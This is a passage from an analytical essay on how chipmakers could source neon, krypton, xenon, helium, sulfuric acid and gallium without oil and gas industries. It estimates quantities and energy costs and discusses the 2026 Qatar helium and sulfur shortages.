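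Some of these plants would need changes to their columns as well as a recovery circuit. A simple nitrogen generator has one column and takes its product as vapour from the top, so part of the neon goes to the factory mixed with the nitrogen. Neon is inert and does no harm there, but the factory then releases it. An engineer could keep the neon using ordinary distillation equipment, either by drawing the nitrogen from slightly lower in the column or by adding a stripping column.

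Gas companies have seldom done this, probably for financial reasons. At the shortage price of about $3 a litre, the example plant's neon would be worth nearly $29 million a year. Neon is normally much cheaper, and a company can buy it from a steelworks that spreads the cost of recovery over far more gas. A chip industry without steelworks would still have neon, but it would lose this saving.

Even with no customer for the nitrogen, a dedicated neon industry would be fairly small. Producing the 540 tonnes of neon used in 2021 would take about 35 billion cubic metres of air a year at 95% recovery. By the standard formula for an ideal gas, compressing a cubic metre of air to six times atmospheric pressure takes at least 0.05 kilowatt-hours. The industry would therefore need a constant 200 megawatts, or perhaps 300 with real compressors, about the output of one medium-sized power station. This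 estimate leaves out the purifiers, which handle tiny flows by comparison.

Chipmakers could also reduce their use of neon by changing the light source. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind, gets its light from a plasma of tin and uses no neon. Factories that have it still use deep-ultraviolet lasers to print many less demanding layers. Tom's Hardware mentions solid-state lasers as a possible replacement for these lasers, but the Chinese versions it describes are not yet powerful enough for a factory.

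### Krypton and xenon

Krypton and xenon don't depend on steelmaking either, because they collect in any plant that distils liquid oxygen. The difficulty is that air contains so little of them. Over a year, the same flow of 64,000 cubic metres of air an hour contains about 620 cubic metres of krypton (2.3 tonnes) and only 48 cubic metres of xenon (280 kilograms).

The krypton would be enough for lasers. Laser gas is about 98% neon, so at most about 2% of it is krypton. Fifty lasers that each used 190 cubic metres of gas a year would need less than 200 cubic metres of krypton, even if all of them were krypton fluoride lasers. That leaves about 400 cubic metres, before losses, for plasma etching, which uses krypton to help carve patterns into the wafer. Whether this is enough depends on the factory, and a memory factory that does a lot of deep etching might need more.

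The supply of xenon is less certain, because the plant in the example could supply only about five litres an hour for etching. A factory that needed ten times as much would have to bring in xenon from nine other plants or process air it had no other use for. It could also try to recover xenon from its exhaust, where the gas is much more concentrated than in air.

Air Liquide considers krypton and xenon recovery economical on air separation units above 3,000 to 4,000 tonnes a day. Engineers usually rate these units by the oxygen they produce, and the example plant takes in air containing only about 460 tonnes of oxygen a day, less than a sixth of the threshold. If Air Liquide means tonnes of air, the plant reaches half to two-thirds of the threshold. Either way, recovery at a single chip factory would probably lose money. A group of factories could reach the threshold by sharing a plant, and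 Linde already supplies clusters of factories by pipeline in Taiwan, South Korea, Malaysia and China. If the threshold refers to oxygen, a shared plant would have to serve about seven to nine factories the size of the one in the example.

This threshold reflects cost, and smaller plants could use the same distillation process. The recovery equipment draws 500 to 1,000 kilowatts on a large unit, which Air Liquide calls a minimal addition to what the main plant uses. An AI economy that needed krypton badly enough could recover it at plants well below the commercial size. Xenon could require processing far more air if chip factories needed more than their own air supply contained, because each extra cubic metre takes about 200 times as much air as a cubic metre of neon.

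## Helium: natural gas, dedicated wells and air

Air contains about 5 parts per million of helium, but gas companies get almost all their helium from natural gas fields. Even Qatar's gas, which is low in helium, contains nearly 80 times as much as air. Chip factories therefore rely on wells that energy companies drilled for fuel. When a war in the Gulf stopped fuel production in Qatar in March 2026, it also cut off a third of the world's helium supply.

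### How helium gets into natural gas

Uranium and thorium in old rocks give off alpha particles as they decay. An alpha particle is a helium nucleus, which becomes a helium atom when it picks up two electrons. Over hundreds of millions of years some of this helium seeps upwards. Much of it reaches the air and eventually escapes into space, but some collects beneath layers of salt or other dense rock.

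The same layers also trap methane, so drillers often find it with helium, even though the two gases have different origins. Helium can also collect with nitrogen or carbon dioxide in places with no oil or natural gas, so a company could in principle drill for helium alone.

### Why liquefied gas is such a cheap source

A plant that makes liquefied natural gas (LNG) chills natural gas until the methane condenses, because ships can carry far more methane as a liquid. Methane boils at −162°C, but nitrogen boils well below that and helium boils at −269°C, so the helium stays a gas, mixed with some nitrogen and leftover methane.

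Suppose 10,000 cubic metres of natural gas contain 4 cubic metres of helium, a grade of 0.04%. If an LNG plant condenses 98% of the gas, the helium stays in the remaining 200 cubic metres, at a grade of 2%. LNG sales pay for this cooling. A helium unit then chills the remaining gas further to condense most of the nitrogen and methane, which leaves crude helium. According to Goodin, crude helium is usually 60 to 80% pure, and the top commercial grade is at least 99.997% pure. Adsorbers remove most of the remaining impurities, and a final stage liquefies the helium for shipping.

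A company that sends its gas down a pipeline has no other reason to cool it enough to separate the helium, so helium sales have to pay for the separation. These companies have usually looked for gas with at least 0.3% helium. The table gives rounded helium concentrations for several sources, though they vary from well to well.

| Source | Main gas | Helium | Gas per cubic metre of helium |
|---|---|---|---|
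| North Field, Qatar | Methane | 0.04% | 2,500 m³ |
| Hassi R'Mel, Algeria | Methane | 0.2% | 500 m³ |
| LaBarge, Wyoming | Carbon dioxide | 0.6% | 170 m³ |
| Saskatchewan wells | Nitrogen | about 1% | 100 m³ |
| Rukwa, Tanzania | Nitrogen | about 5% | 20 m³ |
| Topaz, Minnesota | Carbon dioxide | above 10% | under 10 m³ |
| Air | Nitrogen | 0.0005% | 190,000 m³ |

Production figures give a second estimate for Qatar. Its LNG plants can make 77 million tonnes a year, and it produced about 63 million cubic metres of helium in 2025:

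77 million tonnes ÷ 63 million cubic metres ≈ 1.2 tonnes of LNG per cubic metre of helium

That is about 1,700 cubic metres of gas, less than the 2,500 in the table. One likely reason is that some of Qatar's helium comes from gas it processes for pipelines and other products rather than for LNG. Qatar produces about seven tonnes of LNG for each kilogram of helium.

### The 2026 outage in Qatar

QatarEnergy, the state gas company, makes its LNG at Ras Laffan, an industrial city on the coast. On 2 March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, Qatar's defence ministry said drones from Iran had targeted one of the company's facilities, according to S&P Global's *QatarEnergy suspends LNG production after military attacks* (2026). That day the company stopped making "LNG and associated products", including helium. The quoted words are from its press release, which the Emirati news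 agency WAM carried in *QatarEnergy ceases LNG production following military offensive* (2026).

On 4 March QatarEnergy declared force majeure, which excuses a supplier from deliveries prevented by events beyond its control (MEED, *QatarEnergy issues force majeure to customers*). *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* (Tom's Hardware) dates the first strikes to 28 February and the declaration to 2 March, but QatarEnergy's statements support later dates.

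Missiles hit Ras Laffan again on 18 March and early the next morning. They damaged two of its 14 LNG trains, the parallel production lines of a liquefaction plant. QatarEnergy expected repairs to take three to five years. During that time, it expected to lose 12.8 million tonnes of LNG a year, about 17% of Qatar's exports. It also expected to lose 309.54 million cubic feet of helium a year, about 14% of exports, according to LNG Industry's *QatarEnergy provides production update* (2026).

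The company's list of damage includes the two trains and a plant that turns gas into liquid fuels, but no helium unit. Helium exports were going to fall almost in step with LNG exports because there would be less gas to extract helium from. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that helium supply depends on gas production.

The other 86% of Qatar's helium is harder to interpret because virtually all of it leaves through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Gulf, which the war closed to most shipping. Wells drilled there for helium alone would have been cut off from their customers too. QatarEnergy's chief executive told El Dahan, Mills and Saba (*Iran attack wipes out 17% of Qatar's LNG capacity*) that hostilities had to cease before a restart. Much of the shortage therefore arose because a third of world production had to be shipped through one strait.

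A higher helium price would probably not have persuaded QatarEnergy to repair the trains sooner. At the 2025 American base price of about $12 a cubic metre, the helium lost with the damaged trains was worth about $100 million a year. The company put its total lost revenue at $20 billion a year, so helium made up about 0.5% of it, close to gallium's share of alumina revenue. Even a tenfold rise in the price of helium would matter less to the company than a modest rise in the price of gas.

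### Prices and rationing

World production was about 190 million cubic metres in 2025, so the Qatar shutdown cut supply by about 5.2 million a month. Spot prices doubled within about two weeks, according to the helium consultant Phil Kornbluth in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*. Another analyst in the article put the rise at 50%. Estimates differ because most helium sells on private long-term contracts, so few people see the prices.

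Contract customers paid more as well. The American supplier Airgas told one customer that it would deliver at most half the usual amount and add a surcharge of $13.50 per hundred cubic feet (*Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times). The surcharge equals about 40% of the 2025 base price. In June, Japan's largest industrial gas company, Nippon Sanso, announced average price increases of more than 30% from July (DIGITIMES, *China moves to build helium reserve*, 2026).

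Buyers had no large stocks to draw on, because helium is hard to store for long. It travels as a liquid in insulated containers, and as it warms it turns back into gas and builds up pressure. Kornbluth said most containers hold it for 35 to 48 days before they start to lose too much. Hundreds of these containers, which cost around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East. Helium lasts longer in underground storage, such as the caverns in Texas, but chipmakers can store only about six weeks' supply, according to another consultant cited by Tom's Hardware.

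When helium is short, suppliers cut some customers' deliveries more than others'. Kornbluth expected hospital MRI scanners and rocket companies to get all the helium they needed, and chipmakers to get perhaps 95%. Welders, divers and sellers of party balloons would face deeper cuts.

Asia's big chip-producing countries had relied heavily on Qatar for helium. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium there in 2025. Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar that year, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

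Even so, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix said in March that it had other suppliers and enough stock, and Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced processors, expected no notable impact (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). Both companies had reason to reassure investors. South Korea's trade agency asked American producers for more helium. By the end of July, supply to Asia was shifting from Qatar to the United States (Yu, 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*).

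### From June to November

According to a source quoted in Zawya's *QatarEnergy ready to restart LNG output, reach current capacity in one month*, QatarEnergy was ready in June to restart LNG production and expected to reach its remaining capacity within a month. Later that month an explosion and fire at Ras Laffan killed 13 people and injured 66. The company said its ability to export was unaffected (World Oil's *Deadly blast at Qatar's Ras Laffan LNG complex leaves 13 dead* (2026)).

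On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao, in *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026), read this as a sign that Beijing did not expect the risks to ease soon. China produces only about 3 million cubic metres a year, less than 2% of the world total, so the ban probably did more to protect Chinese factories than to harm foreign ones. Russia, which produces about 18 million, also restricted exports. The US Energy Department designated helium a critical material on 23 October, while Europe struggled to secure supplies (Euronews, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*, 2026).

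Qatar resumed some LNG shipments through the strait in September, using older tankers that transferred their cargo to other ships outside the Gulf. Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* (2026), a summary based largely on Bloomberg reports, puts deliveries in late September at about a third of their prewar level. But QatarEnergy extended force majeure for some Asian and European buyers into November and early December, according to The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026).

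On 6 November, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported that about 30% of world supply, nearly all of Qatar's normal share, was still cut off. Either helium was recovering more slowly than LNG, or the figure dates from earlier in the outage.

Even if SK hynix and TSMC came through the shortage as well as they expected in March, that would be weak evidence that chipmakers could cope in an economy without natural gas. The rest of the world still produced about 127 million cubic metres of helium a year, mostly from gas fields, and chipmakers had priority over most other buyers.

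Chipmakers' helium use is uncertain. Semiconductors, fibre optics and controlled atmospheres account for 17% of American helium use. If that share held worldwide, they would use about 32 million cubic metres a year, a quarter of what remained. Chipmaking is only part of that group, but it probably takes a larger share of helium in Taiwan and South Korea than in the United States. The estimates below use 32 million as a rough figure for chipmaking.

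### Why chip factories use helium, and how much they could save

An etching machine holds the wafer in a near-vacuum, where heat has few ways to escape. The wafer touches the cooled plate beneath it at only some points, so the machine feeds a little helium into the gap. Helium conducts heat about three times as well as neon and eight or nine times as well as argon, and it doesn't react with the wafer. Hydrogen conducts slightly better but is flammable and reactive. Helium also carries other gases, and it reveals leaks because its small atoms pass through tiny gaps.

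Some of these jobs need helium more than others. Goodin says helium and the rare gases can replace each other where the gas only has to provide an inert atmosphere. Argon is cheap and might work for that, but it would cool a wafer poorly. Neon would cool better than argon, but air separation plants produce far too little of it to replace helium in large volumes.

Tom's Hardware also claims that helium is the only gas suitable for cooling extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. The claim is doubtful, and the article cites nobody at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines. Their light travels through a near-vacuum with a little hydrogen, which absorbs hardly any of the light and helps clean tin off the mirrors. Circulating water removes much of the heat. ASML has certified very pure helium from a Chinese supplier, Guangdong Huate Gas, so it may use the gas somewhere, but the certification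 doesn't show that the machines need helium for cooling.

Helium comes out of these processes chemically unchanged, so a factory can capture and clean it. Large-volume American users have seldom done so, though closed-loop systems are becoming more common. Several Chinese companies are developing systems that recover up to 98%, according to Tom's Hardware. A whole factory would recover less, because some helium leaks or leaves in exhaust that is hard to collect. Recovering 80% would still cut the 32 million cubic metres to about 6 million.

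### Wells drilled for helium

Canada produced about 6 million cubic metres of helium in 2025, and most of it came from Saskatchewan wells whose gas is nearly all nitrogen. The operators separate the helium with adsorbers and release the nitrogen. They have no fuel to sell, so helium sales have to pay for both the wells and the recovery equipment.

It has done so at ordinary prices, since Canadian output was the same in 2024, two years before the shortage, and another Canadian facility opened in 2025. Helium is therefore separable, and unlike gallium, it is already the main product of a small industry. Based on the rough figure above, an industry about the present size of Canada's could supply the world's chipmakers if their factories recovered four-fifths of their helium.

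Without recycling, they would need about five times as much helium. If the gas were 1% helium, the wells would have to produce 3.2 billion cubic metres of gas a year. Qatar liquefies more than 100 billion cubic metres a year, so a dedicated helium industry would handle about 3% as much gas and would have to liquefy only the helium.

Producing helium from richer deposits would take even less gas, but these deposits are not yet proven sources. At Topaz in Minnesota, producing 32 million cubic metres of helium would take at most 320 million cubic metres of gas. Pulsar, the company behind Topaz, was still an exploration company when the Wall Street Journal interviewed one of its managers in March 2026. High helium concentrations in a few wells don't show how much gas a deposit holds or how long it will flow.

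Saskatchewan already has working helium plants, and a South African facility began operating in 2025. Tom's Hardware is therefore misleading when it describes new projects in both places as years away, though it may be right to say the same of Tanzania. South Africa's output in 2025 was below half a million cubic metres, and its gas is mostly methane, so it is a poor example of producing helium without also producing fuel.

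Canada has identified helium resources of about 2 billion cubic metres, though not all of that is in nitrogen. If 32 million cubic metres were used each year, it would last about 60 years. But in Binder's models of a fully automated economy, output doubles about once a year. If helium use grew at that rate, Canada's helium would last six years, and the world's identified resources, about 40 billion cubic metres, would last just over ten. Recovering 98% of the helium used would extend either period by five to six years.

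### Helium from air

The atmosphere contains more than 500 times as much helium as all those underground resources, and any helium a factory loses ends up there. An air separation unit can collect helium along with the neon, and purifiers already have to separate the two.

The difficulty is how much air the plant has to compress. Helium makes up 5.24 parts per million of air, so a plant must process at least 191,000 cubic metres of air for each cubic metre of helium. Using the same minimum of 0.05 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre as for neon:

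191,000 × 0.05 ≈ 9,500 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of helium

With real compressors, the figure would be nearer 14,000 kilowatt-hours. At five cents each, the electricity alone would cost about $700, nearly 60 times the 2025 base price of helium. No company would build such a plant while natural gas or nitrogen wells can supply helium.

If an economy had to extract its helium from air, the power required would depend almost entirely on how much helium it recycled. Supplying 32 million cubic metres a year would take about 50 gigawatts of constant power, the output of about 50 large nuclear reactors. If factories recovered 90% of their helium, this would fall to 5 gigawatts, and at 98% to about 1 gigawatt.

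Neon plants could also supply some helium with little extra effort. The air that supplied the 540 tonnes of neon chipmakers used in 2021 also contained about 170,000 cubic metres of helium. That is only 0.5% of the 32 million cubic metres chip factories use in a year. But if the factories recovered 98% of their helium, they would need only 640,000 cubic metres of new helium a year, and the neon plants could supply about a quarter of that.

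## Sulfuric acid: oil refineries, gas plants and smelters

Chip factories use sulfuric acid to clean wafers. Chemical companies make the acid by burning sulfur, most of which now comes from oil and natural gas, so the war that stopped Qatar's helium in 2026 also held up about half of the sulfur normally shipped by sea. Unlike helium, sulfuric acid has a second large source in copper and zinc smelters, which make it from the sulfur in metal ore.

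### How sulfur becomes acid

Crude oil contains sulfur compounds that poison refinery catalysts and form sulfur dioxide when the fuel burns. Refineries react the oil with hydrogen, which removes the sulfur as hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. Raw natural gas often contains hydrogen sulfide too. Refineries and gas plants both remove it by washing the gas with a solution of amines, which absorb the hydrogen sulfide and release it again when heated.

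The Claus process then turns the hydrogen sulfide into sulfur. A furnace burns a third of it, and the resulting sulfur dioxide reacts with the other two-thirds:

2 H₂S + 3 O₂ → 2 SO₂ + 2 H₂O

4 H₂S + 2 SO₂ → 6 S + 4 H₂O

The sulfur goes to an acid plant, which uses the contact process:

S + O₂ → SO₂

2 SO₂ + O₂ → 2 SO₃

SO₃ + H₂O → H₂SO₄

The second reaction needs a vanadium catalyst at 400°C or more. For the third, the plant absorbs the sulfur trioxide in strong acid and then adds water, because mixing sulfur trioxide directly with water forms a mist that is hard to collect. One tonne of sulfur makes about 3.06 tonnes of acid.

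A smelter starts partway through this sequence. Most copper and zinc ores are sulfides, and heating them in air drives off the sulfur as sulfur dioxide. For zinc, the reaction is:

2 ZnS + 3 O₂ → 2 ZnO + 2 SO₂

The smelter cleans the gas and feeds it into the last two steps of the contact process. Chalcopyrite, the most common copper mineral, contains about as much sulfur as copper by weight, so smelting a tonne of copper from it can yield about three tonnes of acid.

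Oil refiners recover sulfur mainly to meet pollution rules, according to *Sulfur*, a chapter of the USGS yearbook (Apodaca, 2025). They therefore produce it whether or not anybody wants it. *Materials Flow of Sulfur* (Ober, 2002) described an industry in which disposing of surplus sulfur was becoming a bigger problem than producing enough.

### Shares of sulfur and shares of acid

Smelters supply a good deal of sulfuric acid but almost no elemental sulfur, the yellow solid. Writers on this market often confuse the sources of the two. IndexMundi's *Sulfur* reproduces USGS estimates for 2023 that count sulfur in every form. The last column shows how much acid that sulfur could make, calculated by multiplying the estimates by 3.06.

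| Source | Sulfur, million tonnes | Share | Acid it could make, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and natural gas | 54.8 | 64% | 168 |
| Unspecified, mostly Saudi Arabia | 9.0 | 10% | 27 |
| Metal smelting | 15.7 | 18% | 48 |
| Pyrite | 5.6 | 7% | 17 |
| Native sulfur | 0.6 | 1% | 2 |

Saudi sulfur almost certainly comes from oil and gas too, and counting it would bring the oil and gas share of all sulfur to nearly three-quarters. Smelters and pyrite roasters mostly make acid directly rather than elemental sulfur, so about 99% of elemental sulfur comes from oil and gas.

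BCInsight's *Pyrite-based acid production* puts smelters' share of sulfuric acid production at almost one third, well above the 18% in the table. Some elemental sulfur never becomes acid, which explains a little of the gap. The USGS figure for Chinese smelters may also be too low, because it stays at 5.7 million tonnes a year from 2019 to 2023, even though Apodaca describes China as investing in new copper smelters. Smelters probably produce between a fifth and a third of sulfuric acid.

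Camba (2026), in *The Hormuz crisis is making low-carbon energy strategies more expensive*, says that oil and gas provide over 90% of supply and lists smelting as a minor alternative. That share is right for elemental sulfur but far too high for acid. Camba also cites a projected shortfall of 100 to 320 million tonnes of sulfur a year by 2040, when demand for acid might be 400 million tonnes. That much acid contains only 131 million tonnes of sulfur, so the shortfall figures must refer to tonnes of acid.

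### How much acid chip factories use

Chip factories use the acid for cleaning and etching. In a common cleaning step, a machine mixes hot sulfuric acid with hydrogen peroxide to oxidise photoresist that is no longer needed on a wafer. The peroxide breaks down into water and dilutes the acid, so the factory has to keep replacing the acid. Leading factories typically need chemicals with impurities in the parts per trillion, according to Semiconductor Digest.

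Chipmakers' share of world acid use is small, but hard to measure precisely. Apodaca's breakdown of American use in 2019 does not list semiconductors, though it includes amounts as small as the 5,000 tonnes of sulfur used in soaps and detergents. GII Research's *Electronic Grade Sulfuric Acid Market* puts sales of electronic-grade acid at $431 million in 2025, and 360iResearch's *Sulfuric Acid Market by Raw Material Source, Grade, Concentration/Strength, Production Process, Application* puts the whole acid market at $14.65 billion, which makes electronic-grade acid about 3% of the market by value.

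Electronic-grade acid's share by weight must be lower than 3%, because very pure acid costs more per tonne. World demand is about 246 million tonnes a year, the baseline in the projection Camba cites, so 3% would be 7.4 million tonnes. If electronic-grade acid cost ten times the average, its share would be 0.3%, or about 0.7 million tonnes. Companies that sell market reports seldom explain their methods, but 7.4 million tonnes is a reasonable ceiling for what chip factories use, especially since makers of displays and solar cells buy this acid too.

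### The 2026 shortage

Sulfur was already expensive before the war. Saloum (2026), in *Sulfur*, estimates that the average American price rose from $46 a tonne in 2024 to $180 in 2025, while world production rose only from 83.9 to 84 million tonnes. One year is a short test, but this is what we would expect of a byproduct, because a refinery that already removes nearly all the sulfur from its oil cannot easily produce more.

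By Saloum's figures, Iran, Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates produced 20 million tonnes of sulfur in 2025, or 24% of the world total. Camba puts the Middle East's share of seaborne sulfur trade at about 50%, all of which passes through the Strait of Hormuz. When the strait closed, importers lost far more than 24% of their supply.

China then restricted exports of acid. It had exported 4.6 million tonnes in 2025, according to Business Today's *Why a sulphuric acid shortage could ripple across Indian companies* (2026), which in April forecast a halt from May. *China’s Sulphuric Acid Production and Sulphur/Sulphuric Acid Imports & Exports* (2026), by the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market, found that exports had practically stopped in June. An analyst quoted in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Mint thought Beijing wanted to protect its fertiliser supply.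 The lost exports were less than 2% of world acid use, but Chile and Indonesia were heavily exposed to the loss.

In China, SMM's sulfur price rose 148%, from 4,180 yuan a tonne at the start of the year to a record 10,353.5 on 16 June. Its index for acid from copper smelters had risen about 92% by mid-July. Smelters did not have to buy sulfur, so their costs had not gone up. National acid output in May was about 19% lower than a year earlier. Over the first five months, output fell in the provinces that make phosphate fertiliser and grew in Anhui and other regions with many smelters.

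#### Copper and nickel

Miners leach some metals out of rock by dissolving them in acid, and the shortage hit these miners hardest. Canadian Mining Journal's *How the sulphuric acid crunch is driving up critical minerals costs* reports estimates by the consultancy Benchmark Mineral Intelligence. About 22% of mined copper comes from leaching. The spot price of acid passed $440 a tonne in Chile and $380 in Indonesia. Indonesian nickel plants leach their ore under high pressure and need more than ten tonnes of sulfur for each tonne of nickel. Sulfur rose from 26% of their costs to 42%, and Mint reported that some plants had begun to cut output.

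South Africa imported 56,300 tonnes of sulfur in the first five months of 2026, 68% less than a year earlier, and cut acid output, according to Argus' *S Africa sulphur imports fall by 68pc, acid output cut* (2026). SMM's *Sulphuric Acid Shortage* (2026) reported in late September that Jubilee Metals' acid costs in Zambia had risen by more than 200% in one quarter and that copper output at its Sable refinery had fallen from 361 tonnes to 250. Other problems may have contributed to the fall at Sable.

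#### Chipmakers

Mint names semiconductor makers among the users of acid, but the production cuts it reports are at nickel mines. The coverage of copper, nickel and fertiliser does not name a chipmaker that ran short either. This is only weak evidence that none did, since chipmakers have little reason to announce a shortage and mining journals have little reason to look for one. But it fits the quantities, because a buyer that takes at most 3% of the acid and already pays extra for purity can absorb a doubling in the price of the raw material more easily than a copper mine can.

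#### The market in November

The price of Chinese sulfuric acid fell from a July peak of 2,107 yuan a tonne to about 1,484 yuan ($222.50) by 6 November, according to *Снижение стоимости серной кислоты дополнительно бьет по рентабельности китайских медеплавильщиков* (2026), an article in the Russian metals journal Металлургический бюллетень. The fall further reduced Chinese copper smelters' profits. Mines normally pay smelters a fee to process copper concentrate, but there are now so many smelters that they pay the mines instead. The fee reached a record low of minus $246.40 a tonne on 30 October.

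A tonne of concentrate that is 30% sulfur yields about 0.9 tonnes of acid. That acid was worth around $285 at the July peak, enough to cover the October fee, but only about $200 in early November. Smelters also earn money from gold, silver and any copper they recover beyond what they paid for, but two large Chinese smelters still said they would cut production, and others extended their maintenance. The price of acid can therefore affect how much the host industry produces, unlike the price of gallium.

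### Acid without oil or gas

An economy that stopped refining oil and processing gas would lose up to three-quarters of current sulfur production. Three established processes could replace some of that loss, and each has operated at a scale well above the lower estimate of chip demand.

#### Melting sulfur underground

Some deposits contain native sulfur, which is not combined with other elements. The Frasch process extracts it without digging. Georgia Gulf Sulfur, an American supplier, describes a well 500 to 3,000 feet deep with three concentric pipes. Superheated water goes down the outermost pipe and melts the sulfur, which has a melting point of about 115°C. Compressed air from the innermost pipe then pushes the molten sulfur up through the pipe between them. The product is at least 99.5% pure.

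American Frasch mines produced 8 million tonnes in 1974, three-quarters of the country's elemental sulfur (Ober 2003, *Mineral resource of the month*). That much sulfur would make more than 24 million tonnes of acid, over three times the ceiling for chip factories. In the 1980s the Frasch process still supplied 22% of the world's 50 million tonnes of sulfur (d'Aquin 2005, *Industrial Minerals 2004*). Cheap sulfur from refineries then drove the mines out of business, and the last American one closed in August 2000. Poland produced 471,000 tonnes by the Frasch process in 2023, enough for 1.4 million tonnes of acid.

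Apodaca called the Frasch process high-cost and expected new projects only if sulfur prices rose enough. The cost comes largely from heating water, which any boiler can do. Geology is a firmer limit than cost, because the deposit has to hold the hot water long enough to melt the sulfur.

#### Roasting pyrite

Pyrite, or fool's gold, is a common iron sulfide that is 53% sulfur by weight. Roasting it gives sulfur dioxide for the contact process:

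4 FeS₂ + 11 O₂ → 2 Fe₂O₃ + 8 SO₂

Each tonne of acid takes about 0.61 tonnes of pure pyrite and leaves 0.41 tonnes of iron oxide. The reaction gives off heat, so a roaster needs little fuel once it is running. The world got 5.6 million tonnes of sulfur from pyrite in 2023, 5.2 million of it in China. That total could make 17 million tonnes of acid, so chip factories could get all their acid from less than half of it, even at the ceiling of 7.4 million tonnes.

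Companies avoid pyrite because cleaning up after mining it is expensive. Exposed pyrite reacts with air and water to form acid that runs into streams, and the residue from roasting it can contain arsenic and other metals. These costs make it hard for pyrite to compete with sulfur that refineries have to remove anyway, but that competition would end if the refineries closed.

An industrial economy can probably get most of its sulfur from mines, as it did in the past. Before the mid-1950s, most sulfur came from Frasch mines and pyrite, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Refineries Now Major Source of Elemental Sulfur*. Less sulfur was produced then, but still far more than a chip industry would need.

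#### Capturing sulfur dioxide at smelters

Smelters already supply whole regions. In north Queensland, a copper smelter and a zinc smelter met most of the demand for sulfuric acid in 2023, which totaled 1.23 million tonnes, according to the Queensland Government's *Sulphuric acid supply study*. Kansanshi, a single copper smelter in Zambia, made about 1.1 million tonnes in 2025. One smelter of that size could supply all the world's chip factories if they use 0.7 million tonnes a year, but they would need about seven if their use is at the ceiling.

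Acid from a smelter can carry traces of mercury, arsenic and selenium from the ore. Electronic-grade acid needs extra purification whatever its source. One method boils sulfur trioxide out of very strong acid, leaving most of the metals behind, and then dissolves the sulfur trioxide in ultrapure water.

Gypsum, which is calcium sulfate, is a more distant possibility. Saloum calls the sulfur in it "almost limitless". Heating gypsum with carbon releases sulfur dioxide, but this takes much more energy than roasting pyrite, which supplies its own heat. BCInsight's *Sulphur 420 Sep-Oct 2025* (2025) reports that a Chinese company, Hubei Xingfa, will build a plant to make acid from phosphogypsum, a waste from fertiliser production, in a project of 2 million tonnes a year.

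### Metals make acid and use it up

Smelter acid still ties chipmaking to a host industry, copper or zinc production, but producing only about a third of a tonne of copper yields a tonne of acid. A more serious objection is that metal production also consumes acid, so the metals industry might have none to spare.

Whether a mine produces or consumes acid depends on its ore. Sulfide ore gives off sulfur in the smelter. Oxide ore contains little sulfur, and miners usually leach it:

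CuO + H₂SO₄ → CuSO₄ + H₂O

An electric current then deposits the copper and regenerates the acid:

2 CuSO₄ + 2 H₂O → 2 Cu + 2 H₂SO₄ + O₂

The mine has to keep adding acid because other minerals in the rock also react with it. Without those reactions, it could in theory reuse the same acid indefinitely. Nickel ores of the Indonesian type use up much more acid because they are full of iron and magnesium. Producing a tonne of nickel from these ores takes as much sulfur as smelters could capture while making about ten tonnes of copper from chalcopyrite.

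The metals industry as a whole produces more sulfuric acid than it uses. Apodaca puts ore leaching at about 10% of acid consumption, or 25 million tonnes a year at present demand. Smelters make 48 million tonnes a year based on the USGS figures, or about 80 million based on BCInsight's share. That leaves a surplus of 23 to 55 million tonnes, at least three times the upper bound on chip factories' use. The surplus may have shrunk since Apodaca's estimate, because nickel leaching has grown. Producing another million tonnes of nickel a year from Indonesian-type ore would take more than 30 million tonnes of acid, which alone could eliminate a surplus at the low end of that range.

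Fertiliser production now uses about 60% of the world's sulfuric acid, by IHS Markit's estimate, so the smelters' surplus goes mostly to farming. An economy without oil refining or farms could send that acid to its leaching plants and chip factories instead. It would do best to put those plants and factories near the smelters, because acid is corrosive, expensive to move and hard to store. Users seldom keep more than a few weeks' supply. Elemental sulfur is much easier to store, and producers have stockpiled it in huge blocks in Canada and Kazakhstan. Those blocks could supply sulfur while new pyrite mines were being opened.

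Smelter acid output would grow with copper and zinc production as long as the metal came from sulfide ore. Scrap copper contains almost no sulfur, so an economy that stopped growing and relied on recycled metal would produce little smelter acid. Its chip factories would then need acid made from pyrite or native sulfur.

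## Gallium from alumina refining

Alumina refineries supply almost all gallium. Nobody currently runs a mine for it, although some companies drill wells for helium alone and others mine pyrite for its sulfur. The refineries recover so little of the gallium they handle that a small part of the alumina industry could meet all demand. In the 1980s, a mine in Utah produced gallium without an alumina refinery.

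### How gallium builds up in the liquor

Alumina refineries use the Bayer process. They grind bauxite and mix it with caustic soda at 100 to 270°C, which dissolves the aluminium minerals:

Al(OH)₃ + NaOH → NaAl(OH)₄

Iron and titanium minerals stay solid, and the refinery filters them out as a waste called red mud. It then cools the clear liquid, Bayer liquor, and adds fine crystals of aluminium hydroxide. More hydroxide grows on these crystals, which reverses the reaction and frees the caustic soda. A kiln drives water out of the crystals to make alumina, and pumps return the liquor to dissolve more bauxite.

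Gallium hydroxide dissolves in caustic soda in the same way. About 70% of the gallium in bauxite dissolves and 30% stays in the red mud, according to *Gallium Extraction from Bayer Liquor*, a page by Sunresin, which sells resins for recovering gallium. When the liquor cools, most of the dissolved gallium stays in solution because there is so little of it, and it recirculates with the caustic soda.

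The build-up is slow. Two tonnes of average bauxite contain 100 grams of gallium, of which 70 grams dissolve, and yield about a tonne of alumina. A refinery typically gets around 80 grams of alumina from each litre of liquor before reusing it:

80 g of alumina × 70 g of gallium per tonne of alumina ≈ 5.6 mg of gallium per litre on each trip

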